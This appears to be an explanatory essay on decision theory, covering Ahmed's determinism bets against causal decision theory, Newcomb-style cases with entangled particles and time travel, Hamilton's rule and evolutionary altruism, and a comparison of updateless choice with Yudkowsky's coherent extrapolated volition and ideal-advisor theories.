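Determinism causes more trouble for CDT when you can bet on it. Arif Ahmed devised the bets, and Kment discusses several versions in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. In the simplest, you are certain that determinism is true, and you can either raise your arm or keep it down. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws of nature, guarantees that you will keep it down.

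| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

You can't affect the past or the laws, so under CDT you use the same probability p for P in both rows:

U(raise) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

U(keep down) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

CDT recommends raising your arm. But if you raise it, P is false and you lose $1, whereas if you keep it down, P is true and you win $1. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer may find the million, but here you are certain that nobody who raises an arm will win the $10.

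In another bet, you have strong evidence that a deterministic theory L gives the true laws of nature. You must affirm or deny L, and you care only about saying something true. Obviously you should affirm it. But to work out what would happen if you acted differently, causal theorists usually hold the past fixed and allow a small violation of the laws. Suppose the past and L together guarantee that you will deny L. If you affirmed it instead, after the same past, L would have to be false, and so would your statement. Suppose instead they guarantee that you will affirm L. If you denied it, L would again have to be false, so your denial would be true. In both cases, denying L is at least as good as affirming it, however strong your evidence for L.

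A causal theorist could instead keep the laws fixed and let the past vary. This gives the right answer to both bets, but Kment constructs another bet where it fails. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2022) also uses two such cases to pose a dilemma for causal decision theory.

Several people have tried to rescue causal decision theory. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, develops an account on which both the laws and the initial state of the universe would have been the same if you had chosen differently. Timothy Luke Williamson and Alexander Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, consider using impossible worlds, which would give causal theorists a problem similar to the one FDT has with logical counterfactuals. James Joyce argues that if the past settles your act, you have no real choice, so you should consider only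 the possibility that it doesn't. Kment replies with a choice between two bets. The first pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing otherwise. The second pays $1 if determinism is false and costs $1,000,000 if it is true. On Joyce's reasoning, you should take the second bet even if you are almost sure that determinism is true.

Kment's own theory has two parts. You hold fixed everything that you are certain your decision doesn't affect, and you evaluate each act on the assumption that those fixed facts allow it. The past allows you to raise your arm only if P is false, so raising it is worth −$1 and keeping it down is worth $1. If you are certain that the past and the laws settle what you will do, Kment's theory agrees with EDT. If you are certain that they don't, it agrees with CDT. In Newcomb's problem, with a 99% accurate predictor and an even chance that the million is there,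 it gives

| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Certain that the past settles your act | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Certain that it doesn't | $500,000 | $501,000 |

An obvious objection is that the advice changes too abruptly. Suppose you believe that the past gives one of your two acts a 99% chance, then 99.9%, then 99.99%. Under Kment's theory, you should take both boxes at every stage, and switch to taking one only when you become certain that the past determines your act. Kment answers that the probabilities you should be using also change abruptly at that point, because only then can you learn anything about the prediction from the assumption that the past allows you to take one box. That explains the jump, but it won't reassure anyone who finds the jump itself implausible.

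Most people are unsure about determinism, and for them the theory gives a weighted average. Let d be your probability that the past settles your act, and suppose you start out thinking that you are equally likely to take one box or two. Half of the deterministic possibilities rule out each act, so in evaluating either act you give determinism a weight of d / (2 − d). One-boxing is then better when

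979,000 × d > 1,000 × (2 − 2d)

that is, when d is above 2/981, or about 0.2%. Few people could be more confident than that that determinism is false, since some interpretations of quantum theory are deterministic. So although Kment wanted to keep what is right in CDT, the theory will tell nearly everyone to take one box in this example.

In Kment's theory, physics does constrain the choice, because the weight each formula gets depends on your opinion about determinism. But this doesn't help TDT, because someone certain of determinism should follow EDT in the chewing-gum problem too, where TDT was meant to differ from EDT.

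Schwarz isn't convinced by the first bet. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, a blog post about Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, he compares P to a prediction that you will keep your arm down. You might hope that someone made this prediction, but you can't bring it about now, so he is inclined to raise his arm. He suspects that people disagree because they imagine a bookmaker who watches what you do and pays accordingly. The money would then depend on your act, and CDT would also recommend keeping your arm down. To avoid this, he would replace P with a long list of possible states of the distant past. That change may matter for FDT, because what the past *guarantees* about your arm plausibly depends on the output of your decision function, while the actual state on the list is causally upstream of you, like the gene. FDT would then seem to recommend keeping your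 arm down in the original bet and raising it in Schwarz's version.

Schwarz regards the bet on the laws as a serious challenge. He tentatively answers that there is no fact about what you should do in either case.

### Newcomb's problem with entangled particles

Cavalcanti turns the marble boxes into a game. Alice can take $1,000 and leave, or she can play and win $1,000,000 if the average of F over many boxes is above 2.8. Nearly everyone who plays wins. The host tells her that the boxes somehow predicted which buttons people would press, and that the numbers on the marbles were chosen to match. If she believes him, under CDT she must treat those numbers as independent of what she presses. By Bell's reasoning she expects an average of at most 2, so she takes the $1,000.

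Physicists could run this game with entangled particles, but they don't agree about what causes the correlations. CDT's advice depends on which explanation Alice believes:

| Explanation of the correlations | Highest average Alice can expect under CDT, according to Cavalcanti |
|---|---|
| They have no cause | 2 |
| Influences travel faster than light | 2.83 |
| Something in the past affects both the particles and the choice of measurement ("superdeterminism") | 2 |
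| Influences travel backwards in time | 2.83 |

Few physicists believe in superdeterminism, but Cavalcanti argues that giving it any nonzero probability would make Alice bet against quantum theory. For example, if she thinks it is 1% likely, her estimate of the average is at most 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 2.828 ≈ 2.820. The host can then require an average of 2.825, which the particles will exceed.

This last step looks like a mistake. Alice's prize depends on whether the average passes the mark, and she is still 99% confident that it will. So playing is worth $990,000 to her, and CDT recommends it. The host would have to raise the safe payment above $990,000 to make her refuse, rather than move the mark.

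Ahmed and Caulton (2014), in *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations*, reject Cavalcanti's argument for a different reason, which is that it treats Charlie's choice of button as one of Alice's own acts. Their own argument is meant to work on three of eight possible explanations of the correlations, and they concede that it doesn't work if the many-worlds interpretation is true. The argument uses two devices, each with a three-setting switch. The devices always give the same reading ("yes" or "no") when their switches match, and they agree 25% of the time when the switches differ.

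Schwarz works through a version of this in *Betting on collapse (EDC, ch.6)*. You choose two different settings, then bet that the readings will be the same, which pays $2 if you win, or different, which pays $1. Quantum theory gives

same: 0.25 × $2 = $0.50

different: 0.75 × $1 = $0.75

so you should bet on different readings. Ahmed argues that a causal theorist will calculate otherwise. If neither device influences the other, he says, the chance of a reading on one can't depend on the setting or the reading of the other. But the devices always agree when their switches match, and with independent chances this is possible only if the reading for each setting is already certain. There are three settings and only two readings, so at least two of the settings must share a reading. If you have no reason to treat one pair of settings differently from another, the probability of agreement is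 then at least 1/3. A bet on "same" looks worth at least 67 cents and a bet on "different" at most 67 cents, so CDT permits the worse bet.

Schwarz replies that these assumptions about chance are the ones Bell refuted. Koberinski and colleagues, who include CDT's co-founder William Harper, make the same reply in more detail. Someone who thinks the correlations have no cause still believes in the correlations, so they should use the chances that quantum theory gives, and CDT then recommends the same bets as EDT. Anyone who did accept Ahmed's assumptions would bet badly under EDT too. Ahmed responds that the relevant chances may vary from run to run. Koberinski and colleagues answer that if the chances on every run obey Bell's limit, their average must too.

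I think the reply succeeds for correlations without a cause but is less convincing for superdeterminism. Under superdeterminism, your choice of setting is evidence about the state of the particles but doesn't influence it, so you would face a genuine Newcomb problem. But a two-boxer could respond as Lewis did to the original problem, by saying that the game rewards irrational people, and Cavalcanti admits that this position is available.

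Because of Bell's theorem, causal theorists can't assume that two events are statistically independent, given everything in their shared past, just because neither causes the other. But the theorem doesn't give them a reason to adopt FDT, because a pair of photons isn't computing anyone's decision.

*Contingent Free Choice* (2019) uses the comparison in the other direction, to motivate new physics. It proposes a deterministic extension of quantum theory in which an experimenter's choice may be correlated with things it can't influence, and it attributes causal theorists' decision to take both boxes to the assumption that no such correlations exist. Physicists could test any new predictions of such a theory, but even if the predictions were correct, one-boxers and two-boxers would still disagree about what to do given the correlations.

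### News from the future

Time travel gives people evidence about future events. In one story, you travel to an archaeological dig where you may keep whatever you find. A newspaper from the next day, which is probably accurate, reports that someone with one thumb found a statue that you want more than your thumb. Everybody at the dig has two thumbs, and you have hedge clippers. The philosopher Nikk Effingham thinks you should cut off one of your thumbs. As Bourne and Caddick Bourne explain, he also thinks that a causal theorist should agree.

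His argument starts with a bet on whether a healthy, determined man who travels back to 1930 will shoot his own grandfather before the grandfather has had children. A bookmaker offers you odds of ten million to one on his success. You would be foolish to accept, because you know the grandfather survived. Something will go wrong, even if it has to be a fluke such as a well-kept gun jamming. So when you consider what would happen if the man fired, you should hold fixed that the grandfather lives, not that the gun works.

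Effingham then applies this to an enemy whom you can trick into trying to use a time machine. Effingham argues elsewhere that most journeys into the past are impossible. Here, the only thing that could stop the enemy is a virus that has a tiny chance of killing him first. You lose 20 units of utility by tricking him and gain 1,000 if he dies. Since the journey can't succeed, Effingham reasons that if you tricked the enemy, the virus would kill him and you would gain 980 overall. Effingham counts this as a kind of causal influence on the virus, although nothing physical connects the trick to the virus.

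The philosopher Huw Price draws the more radical conclusion that cases of foreknowledge show CDT to be mistaken in general. According to *Local Causality, Probability and Explanation* (2016), Price takes what we call causal dependence to be a guide to the probabilities that a follower of EDT needs. On this view, if you have good evidence that an outcome is correlated with your act, you can't consistently say that the act makes no difference to it.

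Bourne and Caddick Bourne think a causal theorist can resist both arguments and still take two boxes. They suggest that people confuse being irrational with looking absurd. Suppose you aren't superstitious and walk under a ladder in front of a friend who is, then immediately trip and drop your keys down a drain. You look ridiculous, but you made no mistake. Newcomb's problem can make anyone look ridiculous in this way, because the two-boxer goes home without the million and the one-boxer passes up $1,000. They conclude that such cases can't be used to test decision theories.

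They are right that the winnings can't settle the matter, for the reason they give about shared predictions. But their conclusion is too strong if it covers every strange case. Ahmed's bet on the laws led several causal theorists to revise their theory because they could not accept what the theory advised in that case.

Physics plays little part in the time-travel cases. The bet on the grandfather depends on the point that nobody can make a single moment happen twice in different ways, which Yudkowsky's lamp also illustrates. If a good predictor's note replaced the newspaper, the causal theorist would have no reason to pick up the clippers. A real time machine would matter if the predictor in Newcomb's problem had used it to watch you choose. Your choice would then have caused the prediction, and an ordinary causal theorist would take one box.

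## Comparing the motivation with evolutionary biology

Some birds feed chicks that aren't their own, and worker ants raise the queen's offspring instead of having any themselves. Biologists call such behaviour *altruism* if it lowers the helper's reproduction and raises another animal's, whatever the motive. Altruism can spread if helpers tend to meet other helpers, as the biologist William Hamilton explained in 1964. Without this tendency, it should die out, because animals that accept help and give none should leave more offspring. The twin Prisoner's Dilemma is similar, because each twin does better by confessing, but twins who stay silent are paired with each other. Since altruism did evolve, some people conclude that staying silent, the supposedly irrational choice in such dilemmas, is rational.

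### Hamilton's rule

Suppose animals meet in pairs, and each either helps its partner or doesn't. Helping lowers the helper's fitness by c = 1 unit (roughly, one surviving offspring) and raises the partner's by b = 3.

| | Partner helps | Partner doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Animal helps | 2 | −1 |
| Animal doesn't help | 3 | 0 |

Whatever the partner does, an animal loses 1 by helping. But helpers may have better partners. Let r be how much likelier a helper is than a non-helper to meet a helper:

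r = P(partner helps | animal helps) − P(partner helps | animal doesn't help)

On average, helpers gain b × P(partner helps | animal helps) − c, and non-helpers gain b × P(partner helps | animal doesn't help). The difference is rb − c, so helpers do better exactly when

rb > c

This is *Hamilton's rule*. With these numbers, helping spreads when r is above 1/3. If 20% of the population are helpers, the averages are

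| r | Helpers who meet a helper | Non-helpers who meet a helper | Helpers' average | Non-helpers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 40% | 15% | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| 1/3 | 47% | 13% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 2 | 0 |

Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, also derive the speed of the change. If p is the proportion of helpers and w is the population's average fitness, p changes in one generation by

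(rb − c) × p(1 − p) / w

If every animal has a fitness of 1 before any helping and r is 0.5, then w is 1.4, and the proportion of helpers rises from 20% to about 26% in one generation. If r stays the same, every animal eventually helps.

Biologists can estimate r from pedigrees or by comparing DNA. It is about 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for a grandparent and grandchild, and 1/8 for cousins, so in this example helping would spread between siblings but not between cousins. Unrelated animals can also have a high r. Hamilton pointed out in 1975 that it makes no difference whether altruists end up together because they are related, because they recognise one another, or because the gene for altruism also makes them settle in the same places.

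### The match with evidential decision theory

Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"*, shows that biologists who calculate fitness in this way are using the formula for EDT. If animals pair at random, you can find a strategy's average fitness from how common each strategy is in the population. If they don't, you need to know how common each strategy is among the partners of animals that play B:

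Fitness(B) = Σ P(partner plays A | animal plays B) × fitness of B against A

This is the earlier formula for V, with the partner's strategy as the state and fitness as the utility. Skyrms first made the connection in 1994, in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision*, whose title refers to Richard Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision*. An EDT agent that cared only about its own offspring and took its probabilities from these frequencies would help in exactly the cases where helping spreads.

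FDT is a weaker match. Hamilton's r includes every correlation between partners, whatever its cause, while an FDT agent counts only those that arise because the partners compute the same function.

Suppose that, in the chewing-gum problem, the CGTA gene alone determines who chews gum, and the abscesses kill people before they have children. Then 89% of chewers die young, compared with 11% of everyone else, and chewing becomes rarer in each generation even though it protects everyone who does it. A separate mutation that made people chew without giving them abscesses would spread, so the outcome depends on which genes are available. If the evolution of altruism supports one-boxing, then by the same reasoning the decline of chewing supports giving up gum, which is a conclusion TDT and FDT were designed to avoid.

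### Types and acts

Suppose one helper in the population where r is 0.5 can, unlike the other animals, choose what to do. It already has a partner, who will help with probability 0.6. It gains 0.8 on average if it helps and 1.8 if it refuses. Its choice doesn't affect which partner it has.

Hamilton's rule compares 0.8 with 0.3, the averages for two groups of animals with different partners. A causal theorist can accept the rule and still say that this animal would do better to refuse, if it cares only about its own offspring. This is the same disagreement as in the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument. Skyrms says that the "real players" in evolutionary game theory are the strategies, because they persist while individuals come and go. A strategy's fitness is an average over all the individuals who play it, each of whom has one particular partner.

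Biologists often predict which trait will evolve by asking which one a rational animal would choose. The philosopher Elliott Sober called this the "heuristic of personification" and argued in 1998 that it fails for altruism. A rational animal would refuse to help, because refusing is the dominant act, yet helping can evolve. Sober added that this conclusion depends on the dominance principle, which people dispute in Newcomb's problem.

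### What a rational animal would have to want

Okasha and Martens try to repair the heuristic by changing what the imaginary animal wants. If each animal wants only offspring of its own, two rational animals will both refuse to help, which is the wrong prediction whenever rb is greater than c. If each instead values its partner's offspring r times as much as its own, helping changes its utility by rb − c whatever the partner does, so two rational animals help each other exactly when helping evolves. Biologists call this weighted total of offspring *inclusive fitness*, although Hamilton's original definition left out the help that an animal receives.

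Two different agents would behave the same way. When r is 0.5, an EDT agent that cares only about its own offspring calculates that helping is better by 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, because helping is evidence that its partner helps. A CDT agent that cares half as much about its partner's offspring as about its own also gets −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5. Observing that animals help therefore can't show which theory is correct.

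Johannes Martens prefers the causal description. In *Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory*, he compares two mathematically equivalent ways of calculating fitness. One counts the offspring an animal has, including any that it owes to its partner's help. The other, inclusive fitness, counts the effects of the animal's own behaviour on itself and others. Martens argues that inclusive fitness has the structure of CDT, and that only this version clearly separates the causes. *Hamilton's two conceptions of social fitness* (Birch 2016) adds that the two are equivalent only under certain assumptions, including that the animal controls the effects credited to it. Birch thinks that without such control, inclusive fitness isn't appropriate but the other calculation may be.

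The rescue also requires that costs and benefits simply add up. Suppose that two helpers who meet get an extra 2 each, so that each gains 4, and let r be 1/4. When helpers are rare, they average

1/4 × 4 − 3/4 × 1 = 0.25

while non-helpers get almost nothing, so helping spreads. But an agent that cares a quarter as much about its partner as about itself, and expects the partner not to help, calculates −1 + 1/4 × 3 = −0.25 and refuses. Two such agents could go on refusing for ever.

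Okasha and Martens find that a different utility function, which the biologist Alan Grafen suggested in 1979, gives the right prediction:

r × (your payoff if your partner did the same as you) + (1 − r) × (your payoff given what your partner actually does)

For helping a partner who doesn't help, the function gives 1/4 × 4 + 3/4 × (−1) = 0.25, so the agent helps. TDT would give the same formula for a partner who runs your computation with probability r and otherwise acts independently. A CDT agent with these preferences would therefore behave like a TDT agent, but the preferences are strange because they assign value to payoffs that nobody receives. Okasha and Martens have shown only that the function works in a simple model with two players and asexual reproduction.

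### Whether evolution favoured the "irrational" choice

A LessWrong post, *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, argues that evolution has given us a decision theory that recognises more than causal benefits. It compares natural selection to the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem, because the driver rescues only people who will pay afterwards, and only parents who look after their children leave descendants. Parents may look after their children because they value their children's welfare for its own sake, or they may value only their own welfare but have inherited a decision theory that makes them act against it. The post argues that both explanations predict the same behaviour, and prefers the second because it makes fewer assumptions. It also quotes Gary Drescher, who suspects that natural selection favoured minds that act on non-causal connections because it is correct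 to do so.

This argument isn't convincing. A parent who feeds a child causes the child to live, so a CDT agent who loves the child will also feed the child. The post's two explanations also don't always predict the same behaviour, since a selfish FDT agent and a caring CDT agent treat an unconnected stranger differently. The comparison with the driver is imperfect too. You exist because your ancestors looked after their children, but neglecting your own children wouldn't undo your existence, just as remaining childless wouldn't in Schwarz's Procreation case.

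The first reply to the post suggests that evolution left our decision theory alone and instead made us dislike breaking promises, lie badly, and read other people's faces well. A real hitchhiker would sincerely promise to pay, the driver would see that the promise was sincere, and the hitchhiker would then pay to avoid the discomfort of breaking the promise.

Schwarz gives much the same answer. He accepts that situations like blackmail and the Prisoner's Dilemma probably arose often in our evolutionary past, and that people who made the "irrational" choice had an advantage. But evolution could have produced those choices by giving us pride and concern for others.

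Concern for others can't replace correlation in every game, however, as one of Skyrms's examples shows. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 2 each, but a defector who meets a cooperator gets 7 and leaves the cooperator with 1. If clones always meet clones of the same type, cooperators get 3 and defectors get 2, so cooperation spreads. But if two clones follow CDT and each cares about the other as much as about itself, both want the largest total, which is 6 if both cooperate, 4 if both defect and 8 if only one defects. A clone who expects the other to cooperate will therefore defect. This doesn't refute Schwarz, who claims only that evolution needn't have changed our decision theory.

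### Emotions as commitments

The economist Robert Frank developed a fuller account of this kind in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). He argued that emotions such as guilt, anger and love commit us to acting against our narrow interests when the time comes. A person who would feel guilty about cheating can be trusted, and a person who would take revenge however much it hurt them is dangerous to exploit. These emotions benefit us only if other people can detect them, and Frank thought they often can, because a blush or a tone of voice is hard to fake.

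To see how well people need to read each other, go back to c = 1 and b = 3, and suppose that half the population is honest. Honest people help anyone they judge to be honest, and dishonest people help nobody. If these judgements are right 80% of the time,

honest: 0.5 × 0.8 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.7

dishonest: 0.5 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.3

Honest people do better as long as the judgements are right more than two thirds of the time. This cutoff comes from invented numbers and depends on how many people are honest. If faking became easy, accuracy would fall towards 50% and dishonest people would do better. Frank expected some cheats to survive in any case, because checking people takes effort and is hardly worth it when nearly everyone is honest.

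All of this is compatible with CDT. The emotion shows in your face before the other person decides, so it influences their decision causally, just as a commitment made before the predictor's scan influences the prediction. Our emotions also seem too crude to come from a hidden FDT calculation. For example, people get angry with vending machines, which don't predict how anyone will react.

### Measuring the rule in birds

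Hamilton's rule has an advantage over most claims in this debate because researchers can measure its terms in the field. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* (Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams, 2014) measures them in a population of these small birds near Sheffield that researchers had followed since 1994. Predators destroy most nests. Late in the season, some birds that have lost their own broods begin to feed another pair's chicks.

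Hatchwell and colleagues compared the birds' DNA and found that r averaged 0.16 between a helper and the chicks, and 0.20 between a helper and the chicks' father. They counted only surviving sons, since most young females leave the area. Each helper raised a male chick's chance of joining the breeding population by 6.2 percentage points. The helper also spared the father some work, which raised his chance of surviving to the next year by 5 points. The figures below include the average brood size (8.9), the proportion of males in a brood (0.53), a pair's yearly output of breeding sons (0.26) and a father's relatedness to his own chicks (0.48).

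| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit through the chicks | 0.16 × 8.9 × 0.53 × 0.062 | 0.0467 |
| Benefit through the father | 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.26 × 0.48 | 0.0012 |
| Cost to the helper | 0.23 × 0.26 × 0.48 | 0.0287 |

The total benefit of 0.0479 is about 67% greater than the cost.

The 0.23 in the last row is the helper's loss of survival, and it was the hardest number to obtain. Of the birds that helped, 56% survived to the next year, compared with only 24% of those that could have helped a relative but didn't. Someone who relied on this correlation would conclude that helping is good for a bird. But the 42% of birds that declined to help seem to have been weaker to begin with. Among birds with no relative to help, 56% survived. Hatchwell and colleagues assumed that this group contained the same share of weak birds, so the strong ones in it must have survived at a rate of

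(0.56 − 0.42 × 0.24) / 0.58 ≈ 0.79

Helping reduced a strong bird's chance of survival from 79% to 56%. The researchers treated r as a correlation but calculated the cost as a causal theorist would, by separating the effect of helping on a bird from what helping indicates about the bird.

The result is less secure than the 67% figure makes it look. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on a chick runs from 2.4 to 11 percentage points. At the lower end, the total benefit would be about 0.019, less than the cost.

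### An experiment with simulated robots

*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) had more control because it used simulated robots. Groups of eight robots pushed food items towards a white wall. A robot could keep the reward for an item or share it among the other seven, and 33 genes determined how it moved and whether it shared. Waibel and colleagues set r by varying the number of clones in each group. They ran 20 populations for 500 generations under each of the 25 combinations of five r values and five cost-to-benefit ratios.

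In every case, altruism became common when r was greater than c/b and stayed rare when r was smaller. When the two were equal, the robots shared about half the items on average, with large differences between populations, as you would expect if chance alone determined the outcome. The rule held even though single mutations often had large effects, which violates one of its usual assumptions. However, the researchers designed the rewards so that costs and benefits were additive, so they didn't test additivity, the assumption that causes the most trouble.

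### A version of the rule that cannot fail

van Veelen (2018), in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?*, points out that the answer depends on how you define b and c. You can define them by what would happen if one animal switched from not helping to helping. In the earlier example where two helpers who met got an extra 2 each, c is then 1 and b is 3 as long as nobody else helps. With r at 1/4, rb is only 0.75, so the rule predicts that helping will die out. In fact it spreads, so the rule fails.

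Or you can define them by *regression*, which means fitting the best straight-line relationship between an animal's fitness, its own behaviour and its partner's. By the formulas that Okasha and Martens give, the cost in this example becomes 0.6 and the benefit 3.4 when helpers are rare. Then

1/4 × 3.4 − 0.6 = 0.25

and the rule is correct again. It always will be, because the regression takes its costs and benefits from the fitness differences that the rule is supposed to predict. Van Veelen concludes that no experiment can test this version. *The inclusive fitness controversy* agrees with critics that it is "tautology-like". *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* (2016), also by Okasha and Martens, shows that the regression's cost can differ from the cost you would find in an experiment.

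FDT's record of success has a similar weakness when its defenders measure performance by the same average that FDT maximises. Biologists can avoid the problem by fixing b and c in advance, as in the robot experiment. Van Veelen also thinks that most field studies don't test the rule, because they start from an existing behaviour and don't allow for non-additive effects. The study of long-tailed tits may therefore explain why the birds help without testing whether the rule could be wrong.

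### What counting offspring can settle

Biologists who disagree about how to interpret Hamilton's rule can still agree on how to measure r and on which type of animal is becoming more common. Defenders of FDT have no comparable way to tell whether two people are running the same algorithm. Even the similarity scores that Kundu and colleagues calculated for language models don't show why the models' answers match.

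Suppose that people inherited a tendency to take one box or two, and had children in proportion to their winnings. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxers would have 90 times as many children as two-boxers and would soon take over. Defenders of two-boxing would agree, but would add that a mutant who looked like a one-boxer to the predictor and took both boxes would do better still.

Leaving many descendants isn't a standard of rationality either. A woman who doesn't want children and decides not to have any hasn't reasoned badly, even though she leaves no descendants. Someone who wanted only descendants would still have to decide whether to compare types of people or the acts open to her now.

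## Comparing the motivation with extrapolated volition

People can reason well from what they want and still go wrong, because they may want it only out of ignorance. A person's *extrapolated volition* is what they would want if they knew more and thought better. If you defer to it, you replace your present verdict with that of a better-informed hypothetical self. Updateless agents also defer to a hypothetical self, but one that is earlier and less informed.

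### Fred and the diamond

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asks what goal people should give a superintelligent AI. He starts with a simpler request for help. Exactly one of two boxes, A and B, contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in A, and asks you for A. You know that it is in B. Fred's *decision* is to take A, but Yudkowsky says Fred's *volition* is to take B, since Fred would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was, so giving him A would not really help him.

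Yudkowsky argues that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a human friend shouldn't overrule him, because humans are bad at extrapolating what others want and too fond of interfering for other people's own good.

Correcting a false belief is the easiest kind of extrapolation. Fred might also think longer and find a simpler way to reach a banana than the system of ropes and sticks he had planned. Or he might become more like the person he wishes he were. Suppose he has decided to kill Steve out of hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If Fred would be horrified by his plan once his hatred faded, Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky also wants to extrapolate how people would influence one another as they matured, since nobody forms their values alone.

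For humanity as a whole, the AI would act on wishes that *cohere*, meaning that many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree on them. A strong, clear preference shared by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one shared by 60%. Wishes also count for less if they are hard to predict, contradict each other, or would be hard to explain to the people who supposedly have them. Yudkowsky imagines that our distant future selves will probably prize cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand. That may be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill everyone's life with them.

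He intended all this only as a starting point, which people's extrapolated wishes could replace with something else.

### Ideal advisors

Philosophers had already used similar ideas to explain what makes something good for a person. In Peter Railton's 1986 theory, something is good for you if a fully informed and fully rational version of you would want you to want it. In *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) retells Railton's example of Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk. Clear liquids would be better for him, and an informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want them.

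Railton's informed self is an advisor, not a model to copy. *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* (Tubert 2016) explains why this matters with an example that Michael Smith adapted from Gary Watson. A squash player has lost so badly that she wants to hit her opponent in the face with her racquet. A fully rational version of her would walk over and shake hands. But if the actual player walked over, she could not stop herself from hitting her opponent, so a good advisor would tell her to leave the court and calm down.

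David Lewis extended the approach to value in general. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1999), he says that, roughly, something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He admits that this comes uncomfortably close to implying that different things would have been valuable if our dispositions had been different.

Smith wanted to avoid that kind of arbitrariness in morality. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), he points out that a Berliner who doesn't want to live in Leningrad isn't making a mistake, whereas we think that someone who cares nothing for justice is making one. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he therefore required everyone whose beliefs and desires were beyond rational criticism to end up with the same basic desires. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he still defends a theory of this general kind but calls his earlier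 route to it "a dead end". He now hopes to derive it from what it is to be an agent.

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a forum post by crazy88 and a co-author, explains that ideal-advisor theories define a person's good, while Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), is meant to help an AI find out what that good is. Extrapolation therefore only has to be accurate enough, whereas a definition has to be right in every case. This is much like the difference between a criterion and a procedure in decision theory.

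### The better-informed self and the earlier self

Extrapolation and updateless choice agree about Fred. Before he learns anything, the policy that looks best is to act on what he learns, as in the choice of sandwiches. So even the ignorant Fred wants his better-informed self to decide.

The motivation and extrapolated volition differ in counterfactual mugging. In this example, the coin has landed tails and Omega is asking for $100. You care only about money, and each version of you maximises expected utility given what it knows.

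| Version of you | What it knows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | The coin is fair | Pay, because the policy is worth $4,950 |
| Now | The coin landed tails | Keep the $100 |
| Better informed | The coin landed tails, and exactly how Omega makes its predictions | Keep the $100 |

In counterfactual mugging, extrapolated volition is based on what the agent would want if it knew more. A better-informed agent would still keep the money, because learning more about Omega doesn't bring back the chance of heads. Updateless choice is based on what the agent would have wanted before learning how the coin landed, which is to pay.

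The conflict can cost you money if someone else acts for you. Suppose you tell a friend before the toss to hand over your $100 if Omega asks for it, and you won't hear how the coin landed. After tails, the friend reasons as Yudkowsky does about Fred. You would keep the money if you knew the result, so the friend refuses to pay. If Omega can predict this, you get nothing after heads. A friend who followed your instructions would have earned you $4,950 on average.

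The location of Fred's diamond doesn't depend on what he would do if he learned it, but Omega's payment after heads does depend on what you, or your friend, would do after tails.

A defender of UDT could object that a self who thought better would be updateless, and would therefore pay. Yudkowsky's proposal includes better thinking as well as more knowledge, so this is possible. But you can't work out what the better thinker would do without first deciding whether paying is rational, and a causal theorist will expect her to follow CDT. Appealing to extrapolated volition therefore gives UDT no independent support.

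Another difference is that an updateless agent goes back to its earlier probabilities but keeps its utilities, whereas extrapolation can change what a person wants, as it does when Fred stops hating Steve. Defenders of UDT have to say how much the earlier self doesn't yet know, while defenders of extrapolation have to say both what the later self has learned and what kind of person she has become by learning it.

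### Which ideal self, and in what order it learns

The philosopher David Sobel (not the Sobel who devised the Popcorn Problem) published the best-known objections to ideal advisors in 1994. One objection, as crazy88 and a co-author explain, is that you have too many advisors. Your outlook changes over time, so the informed version of you at 20 may disagree with the informed version of you at 50. Choosing one of them seems arbitrary, and combining their advice requires a way to weigh it.

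Sobel also doubts that a single advisor could learn everything relevant. If you have to experience some lives to know what they are like, the order matters. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) gives the example of all the first kisses you might have had. After the first few, you can no longer experience one as a person who has never kissed anybody. You could experience even ten lives in more than 3.6 million orders, and each might produce a different advisor.

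The advisor could avoid this by forgetting each life before starting the next, then remembering them all at the end. But Sobel objects that remembering a life from a very different point of view may not be much like living it, and that the process might drive the advisor insane. The advisor might also become so used to perfection that it thinks an ordinary person would be better off dead.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, questions whether a fully informed advisor is possible. Norlin (1995), reviewing the paper, illustrates the problem by noting that you can try both liquorice and peach ice cream without becoming a different person. But to appreciate both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of complete insensitivity, an advisor would have to change so much that it might have no personality left with which to prefer either.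 Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine. The advisor could also know less, perhaps only as much as you are capable of knowing.

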